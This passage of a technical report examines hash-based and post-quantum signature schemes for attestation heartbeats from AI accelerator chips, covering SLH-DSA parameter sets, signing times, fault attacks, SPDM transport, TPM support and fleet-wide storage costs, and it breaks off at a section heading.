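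The attacker learns more as signatures accumulate. Fluhrer and Dang (2024), in *Smaller Sphincs+*, give the probability that an attacker can forge a signature on one random digest after the chip has made 2ᵐ signatures:

p = Σ (λᵍ e^−λ / g!) × (1 − (1 − 1/t)ᵍ)ᵏ, summed over g = 0, 1, 2, …

g is the number of earlier signatures that used the same FORS key as the new digest. With 2ʰ FORS keys, the average of g is λ = 2^(m−h). The first factor is the probability of each value of g, and the second is the probability that those g signatures revealed the right value in all k sets of t values.

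For 128s, h is 63, k is 14 and t is 4,096. After 2⁶⁴ signatures, the average FORS key has signed twice, and p is about 2^−134. A forger would still need more attempts than it takes to invert a 128-bit hash, so the signature budget is 2⁶⁴. NIST had asked for this number in its call for submissions.

No chip will come close to SLH-DSA's limit of 2⁶⁴ signatures per key. NIST calculates that a signer making ten billion signatures a second would need more than 58 years to reach it. Security would also fall slowly beyond the limit. Fluhrer and Dang estimate that the 256f set, which has the largest signatures, would retain about 100 bits of security after 2⁷⁴ signatures, about a thousand times the limit.

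### Small signatures or fast signing

NIST approved twelve parameter sets, which are six sets of sizes, each available with SHA-2 or with SHAKE, a newer family of hash functions:

| Set | Security category | Layers × levels | Signature (bytes) | Hashes to sign | Hashes to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128s | 1 | 7 × 9 | 7,856 | 2.19 million | 2,214 |
| 128f | 1 | 22 × 3 | 17,088 | 105,000 | 6,500 |
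| 192s | 3 | 7 × 9 | 16,224 | 3.77 million | 3,183 |
| 192f | 3 | 22 × 3 | 35,664 | 169,000 | 9,400 |
| 256s | 5 | 8 × 8 | 29,792 | 3.28 million | 4,692 |
| 256f | 5 | 17 × 4 | 49,856 | 346,000 | 9,500 |

The hash counts for the "s" sets come from *Smaller SLH-DSA*, a NIST presentation (Dang, 2025), and those for the "f" sets were calculated the same way. Attacking a category 1, 3 or 5 set should be at least as hard as breaking a block cipher with a 128-, 192- or 256-bit key, respectively.

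The "f" stands for fast, but the "f" sets are fast only for the signer. To sign with 128s, the chip builds seven trees of 512 one-time keys each, or 3,584 in total. With 128f it builds 22 trees of eight keys each, or 176 in total, so signing takes about a twentieth of the work. But the signature then contains 22 one-time signatures instead of seven, which more than doubles its size. The verifier must check all 22, so verification is about three times slower.

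Even 128s signatures are 2.4 times as large as those from the two-layer HSS key recommended earlier for heartbeats. But a 128s key takes far less computation to create, because the chip needs to build only the top tree to get the public key. That takes 288,000 hashes, compared with 568 million for the HSS key. The two secret values never change and total 256 bits, so a chip could store them in fuses.

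### How long signing takes

According to Dang, computing a 128s signature takes 2.2 million hashes, or about 0.2 seconds on a 3.1 GHz Intel Xeon. The measurement is from a 2022 specification and the processor's design dates from 2013, so a current server should be faster.

Cooper (2024) asked in *SLH-DSA parameter sets* which sets NIST could drop. Stefan Kölbl replied that signing took 645 million processor cycles with 128s, 33.7 million with 128f and 333,000 with Dilithium2, which became the smallest version of ML-DSA. He saw little use for 128f because it was still 100 times slower than Dilithium2.

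Small processors are much slower. Kölbl also cited a benchmark in which verifying a 128s signature with SHA-256 took 7.2 million cycles on a Cortex-M4. Signing needs almost a thousand times as many hashes, so it should take about seven billion cycles, or 42 seconds at 168 MHz. With SHAKE, verification took four times as long.

*Comparative Performance Analysis of NIST PQC Standards* (2026) calls SLH-DSA signing prohibitively slow on low-power microcontrollers. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) measured the energy used for signing on Raspberry Pi boards. ML-DSA used 19–24% more energy than an elliptic-curve signature on the 32-bit boards, but only 1.3% more on the Pi 4. SLH-DSA used so much more energy that the results needed a logarithmic scale.

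Dedicated hardware closes much of the gap. In the 2024 discussion, Markku-Juhani Saarinen described a security processor with a SHAKE circuit that verified a 128s signature in 0.59 milliseconds at 300 MHz. If it computed hashes at the same rate while signing, a signature would take about 0.6 seconds. Protecting the secrets against an attacker who measures power use would probably make signing slower.

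| Platform | 128s | 128f | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon, 3.1 GHz | 0.21 s | 11 ms | Older measurements, cited in 2024 |
| Hash circuit from the earlier section, 500 MHz | 0.28 s | 13 ms | Estimate from hash counts |
| Saarinen's security processor, 300 MHz | 0.59 s | 28 ms | Estimate from 2024 verification time |
| Cortex-M4, 168 MHz | 42 s | 2 s | Estimate from older verification time |

Published times are not always comparable. *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025), a survey, gives 131 milliseconds for signing with the 128s parameter set and 3.6 milliseconds for verifying. That makes signing about 36 times slower, but it takes about 1,000 times as many hashes as verifying, so the two figures probably come from different platforms.

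The circuits can be small. The same survey describes SPHINCSLET, a design for 128s that occupies 10,800 logic cells on an Artix-7 FPGA. For an ASIC, Saarinen needed 36,900 gates for SHA-256 and about 57,000 for SHAKE. But the SHA-2 sets in categories 3 and 5 also need SHA-512, which brought the SHA-2 circuit to 95,000 gates. That circuit was also about 50% slower overall than SHAKE. A chip that already has a SHA-256 circuit should probably use it with 128s, while a new design for the higher categories has good reason to use SHAKE.

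Switching to a different algorithm could speed up signing more than improving the circuit. *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA* (2026) presents a chip design for Mirath, a scheme proposed in response to NIST's call for additional signatures. The design signs 6.6 to 95 times faster than published chip designs for SLH-DSA and about as fast as those for ML-DSA. The closest SLH-DSA design also takes up 2.4 times as much area as the Mirath design.

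For a data centre GPU with a hash circuit, 128s is fast enough for most heartbeats. One signature a minute would keep the circuit busy about 0.5% of the time, and one a second would keep it busy 28% of the time. For ten a second, the designer would need 128f or several circuits. A microcontroller that takes 42 seconds per signature could sign every hour, but signing every minute would take up 70% of its time.

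The chip still needs a rate limit if outsiders can request signatures. An attacker can't use up the key, but a single hash circuit makes only about 3.6 signatures a second with 128s, so anyone who sends four requests a second can keep it constantly busy. Scheduled heartbeats should again take priority over these requests. Unlike an attack on a stateful key, this one does no lasting damage and ends when the requests stop.

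### How a fault can expose a one-time key

An owner who can't roll back a counter can still interfere with the chip while it signs. The one-time keys inside SLH-DSA are safe only if each key never signs more than one value. Fluhrer and Dang describe fault attacks as a way to make one of these keys sign two different values.

Suppose the attacker briefly lowers the chip's voltage while it builds the tree just below the top one, and one hash comes out wrong. Almost every hash in the tree affects the authentication path, so the path leads to a different root. The chip signs this wrong root with a one-time key from the top tree. If that key signed the correct root in an earlier attestation, the attacker has two different signatures from the same one-time key.

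The attacker can then generate their own trees until they find one whose root they can sign with the exposed key. This tree replaces the chip's tree, and the attacker knows all the secrets below it. To forge a report, they vary R until the digest leads to the exposed key. The top tree has only 512 keys in the 128s parameter set, so this takes about 512 attempts per report.

Checking the signature before releasing it catches this fault only in the top tree, whose root has to match the public key. For the trees below, NIST's algorithm has the chip compute each root from the path it is about to send, so a wrong path produces a matching wrong root and the faulty signature is still valid.

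*SLasH-DSA* (2025) describes how an attacker can forge SLH-DSA signatures with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Rowhammer works on ordinary server memory, so it threatens signing software on a server more than an isolated processor with its own internal memory. But an owner with physical access to a GPU can try to cause faults through its power supply or clock.

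NIST's default way of signing makes the attack harder by using fresh random bytes for each signature, so signing the same message again uses a different path through the trees. Without those bytes, an attacker could send the same message twice, disturb only the second signing and compare the results, since both would use the same one-time keys.

Frequent attestation weakens this protection. A chip that signs once a minute uses each of the 512 top keys about every eight and a half hours. Within a few days, an attacker who saves the chip's attestations will have a correct signature from almost every top key, and then one well-timed fault may be enough.

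NIST tells designers to protect against faults but doesn't prescribe a method. A chip could compute everything twice and compare the results before signing each root, which roughly doubles the time. It could also store each top key's signature after checking it and send the stored copy from then on. For 128s, all 512 signatures take 287 kB. They are public, so ordinary memory is good enough, and altering them would only make attestations invalid. The most exposed keys would then be the 262,144 keys one layer down. A chip that signs once a minute uses each of them about every six months.

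SP 800-208 forbids signing the same roots repeatedly in HSS, but an SLH-DSA chip that stores nothing has to do so, which gives an attacker many more chances.

### The smaller sets in draft SP 800-230

Few signers need 2⁶⁴ signatures per key, and a lower limit allows smaller signatures. In April 2026 NIST published a draft of SP 800-230, *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), which defines six new parameter sets that limit each key to 2²⁴ signatures, or about 16.8 million. These sets are intended for signing software, firmware and certificates, and are not approved for general use. The draft requires users to evaluate their systems thoroughly to ensure that no key exceeds the limit.

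Each of three security levels has one set of sizes, again with a choice of SHA-2 or SHAKE. The level 1 set has a single tree with 22 levels and therefore only 4.2 million FORS keys. If the chip makes all the signatures it is allowed, each FORS key will sign four messages on average. The designers allowed for this by giving every FORS key six sets of 16.8 million values. Since there is only one layer, the signature contains a single one-time signature and is 3,856 bytes long, about half the size of a 128s signature. Verifying it takes 311 hashes, a seventh as many as for 128s.

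Signing is very slow because the chip has to build the whole tree and six large FORS trees for every signature. That takes about 1.46 billion hashes, 670 times as many as 128s. *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* (Fluhrer, 2026) shows how to avoid most of this work. When the chip builds the tree to create the key, it can store the 256 nodes eight levels below the root, which take up 4 kB. To sign, it then rebuilds only the part of the tree below one of these nodes, which has 16,384 one-time keys instead of 4.2 million. This reduces the total to 307 million hashes, almost all of them for the FORS trees, which the chip can't usefully store because each FORS key has different ones.

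| Level | Signature (bytes) | Hashes to sign | With stored nodes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,856 | 1.46 billion | 307 million | 4 kB |
| 3 | 7,752 | 2.03 billion | 910 million | 6 kB |
| 5 | 14,944 | 2.34 billion | 1.21 billion | 8 kB |

On a chip that computes ten million hashes a second, a level 1 signature takes 146 seconds, or 31 seconds with stored nodes. A 128s signature takes 0.22 seconds on the same chip. On the Cortex-M4, a level 1 signature would take almost two hours even with stored nodes.

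### Would a chip reach the limit?

At 31 seconds per signature, a chip signing continuously would take about 16 years to make 2²⁴ signatures. In five years it would make less than a third of them, so it is too slow to exceed the limit during its service life, however many requests it receives. It could barely send a heartbeat every minute and could not send one every 30 seconds.

This depends on the speed of the hash circuit. At 33 million hashes a second, a chip with stored nodes could reach the limit in five years, and four of the circuits from the earlier section would almost match that rate. Dang assumed hardware that makes a 128s signature in 0.1 seconds and estimated that it would reach the limit in 2,680 days, or 7.3 years. Dang's slide gives this as 223 months, but the correct conversion is 88. A designer who adds circuits to make signing faster must also add a counter or a rate limit.

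Such a counter needs less protection than the state of an LMS key, where moving the counter back one step can allow a forgery. The security of an SLH-DSA key falls gradually when it makes too many signatures. Fluhrer calculates that level 1 still has 112 bits of security after 2^27.25 signatures, 9.5 times the limit. If a fault returned the counter to zero once, the chip could make at most twice the permitted number of signatures.

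Fluhrer also proposed parameter sets that make more use of stored nodes. For level 1, he suggested a tree with 28 levels and smaller FORS trees. With 32 kB of stored nodes, signing would take 74 million hashes, or about seven seconds on the same chip, and the signature would shrink to 3,664 bytes. The main disadvantage is that creating the key would take about two hours instead of two minutes. The chip could also reach 2^24 signatures in about four years, although it would keep 112 bits of security until 2^29.68 signatures.

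### The debate over the limit

Most of the people who asked for smaller sets wanted to sign firmware. Dang (2025), in *NIST requests feedback on additional SLH-DSA(Sphincs+) parameter set(s) for standardization*, invited comments more than a year before the draft. Jade Philipoom replied that OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, had already produced chips with 128s but wanted smaller signatures and faster verification, because its devices check signatures every time they start. Signing speed didn't matter for this use. Andrey Jivsov mentioned attestation as another possible use because it requires few signatures. This is true for a chip that attests at each restart, but not for one that sends a heartbeat every second.

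Amber Sprenkels and Thom Wiggers of PQShield saw slow signing as an advantage, since it might discourage developers from using these parameter sets for frequent signing. They also suggested that signers count their signatures, and called this "state-light" because a faulty counter would do less harm than it would with LMS.

The telecoms company Ericsson wanted a higher limit for some uses. Mattsson (2025), in *SPHINCS+ Smaller Parameter Sets*, argued on its behalf that a bug in automated signing software could use up 2²⁴ signatures, and that 2³⁰ would be safer. Chris Fenner of Google replied that no reduced set could withstand runaway signing on GPUs. He estimated that a server with eight NVIDIA H100s could compute 80 billion hashes a second and reach the draft's limit in 18 hours with stored nodes. One of the proposed 2³⁰ sets allows 64 times as many signatures but would last only 39 hours,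 because each signature takes much less work.

In Fenner's example, the signing key is in software, so signing can use the full power of the GPUs. An attestation key is in an isolated part of the chip with a much slower hash circuit. Sophie Schmieg, also of Google, made a similar point about dedicated signing modules, and Mattsson agreed that 2²⁴ signatures would probably be enough with a rate limit. By May 2026, Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026) said that the limit "poses no issues for many use cases" and urged NIST to publish without delay. It also asked NIST to warn users that storing nodes speeds up signing, which makes it harder to guarantee that a key stays within the limit.

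A parameter set with a limit of 2³⁰ signatures would suit heartbeats better than anything in the draft. Dang's presentation lists one for level 1 that takes 2.07 million hashes to sign, slightly fewer than 128s, and produces 4,464-byte signatures, 43% smaller than those of 128s. A chip signing once a second for five years would use only 15% of its budget, and the key would still have 112 bits of security at about 15 times the limit. Dang said NIST didn't plan to standardise such sets because it wanted few sets and because lower limits carry more risk if someone exceeds them. That risk is greater at 2²⁴ than at 2³⁰. But Dang also asked whether anyone commonly needs a separate signature for each recipient and can't accept slow signing, and a chip that answers requests from several verifiers fits that description.

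In reply to Dang's request for feedback, Ericsson and Philipoom both suggested still higher limits, with a range of sets going up to 2⁴⁰ signatures. Sprenkels and Wiggers argued against sets that large because ML-DSA signatures are no bigger at the same security level, and ML-DSA signs and verifies much faster. Their argument is convincing for anyone who trusts lattices, but it doesn't help a designer who chose SLH-DSA in order to depend only on a hash function.

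The comment period for SP 800-230 closed on 12 June 2026. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page, with entries up to 29 June, still listed the document as a draft. In a mailing-list post, *SLH-DSA non-standard chain lengths*, conduition (2026) asked for a change to FIPS 205 that would allow other Winternitz chain lengths. NIST replied that it had no plans to revise the standard for now. A designer who must commit a signing circuit to silicon today should therefore use one of the twelve parameter sets in FIPS 205, and keep the number of layers, levels and FORS trees adjustable in firmware in case NIST approves a better set later.

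## Carrying the signatures in attestation protocols

A chip and its verifier need a protocol that supports their signature scheme and can carry signatures of that size. AI accelerators usually use SPDM, which supports SLH-DSA but not LMS or XMSS. The industry group DMTF, which publishes SPDM, added post-quantum algorithms in version 1.4, released in May 2025. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures, and ML-KEM, a lattice-based scheme, for agreeing on session keys.

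### How many signatures one attestation takes

In SPDM a requester asks and a responder answers. When a GPU attests, the GPU is the responder, and the requester is typically the driver or a small management controller on the server's circuit board. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines five responses that a chip can sign:

| Response | Purpose | When the chip signs |
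|---|---|---|
| CHALLENGE_AUTH | Proves the chip's identity | Every time |
| MEASUREMENTS | Reports firmware and configuration | If the requester asks for a signature |
| KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP | Opens an encrypted session | Once per session |
| ENDPOINT_INFO | Gives general information about the chip | If the requester asks for a signature |
| CSR | Requests a certificate for a key | Rarely |

DMTF recommends that a requester get at least one successful CHALLENGE_AUTH before it asks for measurements. A new requester's first attestation therefore uses two signatures, and each later attestation uses one. The first attestation can also use only one signature if the requester's challenge asks for a single hash of all the chip's measurements. The verifier must then know exactly which measurements to expect, since a combined hash doesn't show which one changed.

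Requesting attestations more often doesn't always provide newer measurements. Some chips can measure themselves again on request, but SPDM also allows a chip to return the measurements from its last reset. Polling such a chip every minute may use up a key's limited supply of signatures while providing little new information.

Lost messages need not use up extra signatures. If no answer arrives in time, the requester can resend an identical request, including the nonce. A chip that supports such retries must return an identical response, so it has to keep its last response in memory and send that instead of signing again. DMTF recommends retry support on unreliable links, but for a chip with a stateful key it is worth having on every link.

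### Fifteen post-quantum options, none of them stateful

DMTF's algorithm negotiation message has a bit for each supported algorithm. The post-quantum list has ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87, with signatures of 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes, and all twelve SLH-DSA sets from FIPS 205. It omits LMS, XMSS and the smaller SLH-DSA sets in NIST's draft SP 800-230.

A company that controls both the chip and the verifier could still use LMS. SPDM allows the two sides to negotiate an "extended" algorithm from another organisation's list. One permitted list is the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023), which has included LMS and XMSS since that year. The company could also put LMS signatures in vendor-defined messages. Either way, ordinary SPDM software couldn't check the chip, which removes much of the reason to use a standard protocol. The field for device-specific data in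 a normal CHALLENGE_AUTH response is too small for the signatures, because DMTF recommends at most 1,024 bytes there and the two-layer HSS key recommended earlier makes signatures of 3,284 bytes.

DMTF's certificate rules are also a poor fit for stateful keys. The chip's default certificate should have an end date of 31 December 9999, but a small LMS key might run out of signatures in two years. SPDM has commands for installing a new certificate, and a chip can hold up to eight certificate chains per signing algorithm. But a designer who plans to install spare keys needs a chip that supports the optional multi-key feature, because without it the chip can have only one key pair per algorithm.

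Version 1.4 doesn't support hybrid signatures either, which combine a conventional signature with a post-quantum one so that a forger has to break both. The two sides of an SPDM connection must agree on exactly one signature algorithm. A cautious verifier could attest the chip twice with the same nonce, once with ECDSA (the usual elliptic-curve scheme) and once with ML-DSA, and accept the chip only if both signatures are valid. However, the requester would have to restart the connection in between, which ends all its open sessions with the chip.

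A later version of SPDM may fill these gaps. SNIA's *SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage* (2025), the slides for a September conference talk, invited proposals for SPDM 1.5.

### Sending a 50 kB signature in pieces

At the start of a connection, each side announces two sizes: the largest message it can receive in one piece, which may be as little as 42 bytes, and the largest it can reassemble in memory. If a response is too big for one piece, the chip returns an error containing a handle, a number that identifies the waiting response. The requester uses the handle to fetch the chunks in order, starting from 0, until the chip marks one as the last. The signature covers the complete message, so splitting the message doesn't affect verification.

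Each chunk has a 12-byte header, plus four more bytes in the first one. Suppose the requester can receive 1,024 bytes at a time and the response contains 1,000 bytes besides the signature. Some servers send SPDM messages over I²C, a slow two-wire management bus. At 400 kHz it carries about 44 kB a second, before overhead:

| Algorithm | Signature (bytes) | Chunks | Time on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
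| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 2 | 0.02 s |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 6 | 0.13 s |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 9 | 0.20 s |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 49,856 | 51 | 1.1 s |

If eight GPUs share the bus and each attests once a minute, the attestations take up 15% of the bus's time with 256f and less than 3% with 128s. The same bus may also carry temperature readings and fan commands. A GPU can keep its responses off the bus by sending them over PCI Express, the fast link to the server's processor.

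Memory can be a stricter limit than speed. If a response is larger than the requester can reassemble, the chip returns an error and the attestation fails. A management controller with a 16 kB buffer could accept 128s signatures but none from the other SLH-DSA sets. An operator should check the controller's buffer size before choosing an algorithm, because the controller may be older than the GPU and much harder to replace than the verifier's software.

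### Long certificate chains

Certificates make the size problem worse, because each one contains a signature by its issuer. Three certificates signed with SLH-DSA-256f contain 149,568 bytes of signatures. SPDM's original request for a certificate chain uses two-byte fields for offsets and lengths. These fields can't hold a number above 65,535, so even a chain of two such certificates would be too long.

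SPDM 1.4 therefore has an alternative set of four-byte fields, which allow chains of up to 4 GB. A chip signals support for them with the LARGE_RESP_CAP flag. If a requester uses the old fields for a chain that is too long, the chip returns an error, and the requester should try again with the new ones. The BlueField-3 chain described in the first section would need the new fields with 256f, because it has at least five certificates, which would contain about 249 kB of signatures.

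ML-DSA loses much of its size advantage in certificates, because each certificate also contains a public key. An ML-DSA-87 public key takes 2,592 bytes and an SLH-DSA-128s key only 32. Signature and key together come to 7,219 bytes for ML-DSA-87 and 7,888 for 128s. (ML-DSA-87 is in the highest security category, though, and 128s is in the lowest.)

The requester can avoid fetching the certificate chain for every attestation by asking for a hash of each chain and comparing the hashes with those of the chains it has already checked. If it fetched a chain of three 256f certificates each time, every attestation would carry four signatures' worth of data instead of one.

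The IETF has standardised how certificates identify these algorithms, in RFC 9802 for HSS and XMSS and in RFC 9909 for SLH-DSA. An earlier draft of RFC 9802, *HSS and XMSS for X.509* (2024), notes that the public key and signature identify the hash function and the tree height. A verifier can therefore usually work out a chip's signature budget from its certificate and one signature. A manufacturer could also limit LMS to the certificates it issues. It signs once per chip, in a controlled place, so a single 20-level tree could certify a million chips.

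### Slow signing and SPDM's time limits

DMTF gives a chip 100 milliseconds to answer requests that need no cryptography, such as a request for its capabilities. For signatures there is no fixed limit. The chip announces its own, as a power of two in microseconds. These are the smallest values that cover the signing times from the previous section:

| Chip and parameter set | Signing time | Smallest limit that covers it |
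|---|---|---|
| Hash circuit at 500 MHz, 128f | 13 ms | 16 ms (2¹⁴ µs) |
| Hash circuit at 500 MHz, 128s | 0.28 s | 0.52 s (2¹⁹ µs) |
| Cortex-M4, 128f | 2 s | 2.1 s (2²¹ µs) |
| Cortex-M4, 128s | 42 s | 67 s (2²⁶ µs) |

Even the slowest of these chips can comply. But the announced limit applies to every response that needs cryptography, and the requester must wait at least that long before it resends a lost request. With a limit of 67 seconds, one lost message would delay an attestation by more than a minute.

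The chip can instead announce a short limit and request more time when needed. Suppose a GPU announces 131 milliseconds but takes 280 to sign with 128s. Before the limit expires, it sends a "not ready" error with a token, a suggested wait of 262 milliseconds and a multiplier of 4. The requester waits, then repeats the request with the token. The GPU has to keep the finished response for about four times the suggested wait, or just over a second.

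An SLH-DSA attestation can therefore produce two errors even when nothing is wrong, one because the signature isn't ready and another because the response is too large to send in one piece. Monitoring software that counts these errors as failures would raise false alarms.

Slow signing also gives other software on the server more time to interfere. While the GPU is signing, it may abandon the job if the same requester sends a different request, and a request to restart the connection is always allowed. Malware that controls the driver could keep interrupting the GPU so that it never finishes an attestation. Each interruption wastes only time if the GPU signs with SLH-DSA, but with a stateful key it also wastes a one-time key if the GPU has already advanced its counter.

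DMTF's timing rules are therefore no obstacle to SLH-DSA. Delays matter more at start-up, when a controller may block a device from starting until it has checked the signature. A requester can query several chips at once, so eight GPUs that each take 0.28 seconds barely delay a server, but a microcontroller that takes 42 seconds is much harder to accommodate.

### TPMs and Caliptra chose ML-DSA

Most PCs and servers also have a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security component that signs measurements of the software the machine starts. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification added two post-quantum algorithms: ML-DSA, which TPMs can use for attestation keys, and ML-KEM. The update added no hash-based signing key.

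The group's profile for PCs makes ML-DSA mandatory rather than optional. A TPM that follows version 1.07 must support ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87. One sentence in the profile seemed to allow ML-DSA-44 alone, but the Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) corrected this typing error in August. The errata also treat any algorithm missing from the profile's table as optional, so a manufacturer might add a hash-based scheme, but buyers couldn't rely on other TPMs having it.

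ML-DSA suits TPMs partly because it needs no counter. In wolfSSL's implementation, the TPM derives a 32-byte value from a stored seed and generates the whole ML-DSA key from that value. A December 2025 draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2025) allows TPMs in hardware, firmware or software. An operator can copy a software TPM along with its virtual machine, which could lead to reused one-time keys with LMS but not with ML-DSA.

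Even ML-DSA required changes to the TPM's interface. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* describes larger data transfers between the TPM and the computer. ML-DSA signs the entire message rather than the short hash that TPMs have traditionally signed, so version 1.85 also adds commands for passing a long message to the TPM.

Buyers should look for the term "PQC-ready", which the Trusted Computing Group reserves for TPMs that meet version 1.07. In *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (August 2026), the group said it was still updating its certification programme, so buyers had to rely on the manufacturer's word. It also warned that a PQC-ready TPM doesn't make the rest of the computer ready. A server's TPM could sign with ML-DSA while its GPUs sign with ECDSA.

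Caliptra is an open-source design for the isolated part of a processor or accelerator that checks firmware and holds identity keys. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project. Caliptra 2.x checks two signatures on its firmware, one ECDSA and the other either LMS or ML-DSA. It signs its own attestations with ECDSA and ML-DSA keys, and never signs with LMS. This makes sense because a stateful key is easier for a firmware vendor to manage than for a chip in the field.

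### Finding out what an accelerator supports

Products don't necessarily use the signature algorithms that a standard supports. StorageNewsletter quotes Jas Tremblay of Broadcom as saying that the company's Ethernet cards and storage adapters use DMTF's SPDM and post-quantum standards. These are not AI accelerators, and in the quoted statement he doesn't name the algorithm that signs their attestations. NVIDIA's data centre GPUs attest with conventional keys, as described earlier. A vendor may also call a chip quantum-resistant because the chip checks post-quantum signatures on firmware, even if it signs its own attestations with ECDSA.

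An operator can test directly whether a chip supports ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. In SPDM 1.4, a requester can ask for a list of every algorithm the chip supports, though chips don't have to provide one. The requester can also offer only ML-DSA and SLH-DSA when it negotiates algorithms. A chip that supports neither must reply that it has selected nothing.

### The cost for 100,000 chips

A fleet of 100,000 chips that each sign once a minute makes 144 million signatures a day, or 1,667 a second. The signatures alone take up:

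| Algorithm | Data per day | Average network load | Five years of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 14 GB | 1.3 Mbit/s | 25 TB |
| Two-layer HSS | 0.47 TB | 44 Mbit/s | 0.86 PB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 0.67 TB | 62 Mbit/s | 1.2 PB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 1.13 TB | 105 Mbit/s | 2.1 PB |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 7.2 TB | 665 Mbit/s | 13 PB |

The network load is small for a data centre. Even with 256f, the whole fleet would use less than 7% of a 10 Gbit/s link. However, the chips should spread their heartbeats over the minute, because if they all signed at the same moment, the resulting 5 GB would occupy that link for four seconds.

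The algorithms also differ less in total traffic than in signature size, because an attestation contains more than a signature. An SLH-DSA-128s signature is 82 times as large as an ECDSA signature, but with 1,000 bytes of other data in each response, total traffic grows only eightfold.

Verification also takes little compute. At about ten million hashes a second, one core of the Xeon from the previous section would need 0.22 milliseconds to verify a 128s signature, 0.87 for one from the two-layer HSS key and 0.95 for a 256f signature. Two cores could therefore check the whole fleet's signatures with any of these schemes, provided the verifier doesn't recheck every certificate chain each time.

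Storage costs the most if the verifier keeps every signature. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical order of magnitude for cloud storage, the growing archive would cost about $15,000 over five years with ECDSA, $730,000 with ML-DSA-87, $1.2 million with 128s and $7.9 million with 256f. If each GPU costs $30,000, the fleet costs $3 billion, so even the largest archive adds less than 0.3% to that.

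The smaller ECDSA archive might also become worthless as evidence. Once somebody has a large quantum computer, an operator accused of an undeclared training run could argue that anyone might have forged the old signatures. A trusted record of when each signature arrived would weaken that argument, but hash-based signatures remain convincing without one.

None of these figures would prevent a fleet from attesting once a minute. At one signature a second, every figure is 60 times larger. The 256f archive would grow to 787 PB and cost about $470 million over five years, which would probably rule it out. The archive would cost $74 million with 128s and $44 million with ML-DSA-87. Verification would still need fewer than 100 cores, and the network load would be 40 Gbit/s with 256f or about 6 Gbit/s with 128s.

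An operator could avoid most of the storage cost by deleting old signatures. With 128s at one signature a second, keeping only the last 90 days would take 6.1 PB and cost about $120,000 a month. But a regulator investigating a training run from the previous year would then have to trust the verifier's claim that the signatures had been valid.

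## Reducing the number of hash-based signatures

A chip that sends a heartbeat every minute for five years makes 2.63 million signatures, but few of them have to be hash-based. A designer can cut the number in several ways, each of which gives something up:

| Design | Hash-based signatures in five years | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign every heartbeat | 2.63 million | None |
| Delegate to an ML-DSA key, renewed at each daily restart | 1,826 | Heartbeats depend on a lattice problem |
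| Delegate to an ML-DSA key, renewed monthly | 60 | Heartbeats depend on a lattice problem |
| Sign once for each hour of heartbeats | 43,830 | Proof arrives up to an hour late |
| Sign once to open a daily session | 1,826 per verifier | Third parties can't check the reports |
| Check at random times, once a day on average | About 1,826 | Short violations may go unnoticed |

### Delegating to a faster key

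In delegation, the chip's hash-based identity key signs only certificates for a second key, and the second key signs the heartbeats. If the second key is an ML-DSA key, the chip draws a random 32-byte seed when it starts and derives the key pair from it. The chip then uses its identity key to sign a certificate containing the new public key and the chip's firmware measurements. The verifier checks this certificate once, stores the ML-DSA public key and uses it to check every later heartbeat.

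If the chip generates a new ML-DSA key at every daily restart and signs it with its hash-based key, it makes 1,826 hash-based signatures in five years. It can instead keep the same ML-DSA key through restarts by storing the seed, which *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Reddy, 2026) recommends for small devices. If the chip then renews the key monthly, it needs only 60 hash-based signatures over the same period.

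At that rate, even slow or awkward schemes become practical. A microcontroller that needs 42 seconds for an SLH-DSA-128s signature would spend 42 minutes signing over five years. An LMS tree with only ten levels provides 17 times as many signatures as the chip needs, and its counter would advance 60 times, so the chip could store it in fuses. Renewing at every restart is riskier with such a small tree, because someone who restarted the chip every 30 seconds would use up its signatures in eight and a half hours.

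Delegation also makes fault attacks on an SLH-DSA identity key harder, because the chip seldom uses the same one-time key twice. At one signature a month, it uses each of the 512 top-layer one-time keys an average of once every 43 years.

The verifier needs to know that the new key belongs to the right chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data centre hardware, is drafting a method for this. In SPDM's normal certificate request, the chip signs only with the new key, so the request doesn't show which chip holds it. The draft adds a command that puts the request inside a second message, which also contains the verifier's nonce. The chip signs this outer message with a key the verifier already trusts, which could be the hash-based identity key.

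Many data centre chips derive some of their keys partly from a hash of their firmware. If a chip derives its ML-DSA key this way, the key stays the same until the firmware changes, so the chip needs a new certificate only after an update. But the Open Compute Project warns that reinstalling old firmware brings back the old key, and its certificate then works again. The operator must therefore revoke certificates for firmware with known flaws.

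Delegation doesn't always save bandwidth. An ML-DSA-87 signature is smaller than one from SLH-DSA-128s but 41% larger than one from the two-layer HSS key. ML-DSA also needs more memory. Reddy calculates that a simple implementation of ML-DSA-87 uses at least 79 kB of RAM to sign, although a chip can use a small fraction of that by generating parts of the public matrix only as needed.

Signing time also varies because the chip computes a candidate signature, discards it if it could leak information about the private key, and tries again. Reddy gives an average of 3.9 attempts for ML-DSA-87, with 99% of signatures finished within 16. Over five years of heartbeats at one a minute, the slowest would probably take about 50 attempts, so a verifier shouldn't raise an alarm over one slightly late heartbeat.

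### One signature for an hour of heartbeats

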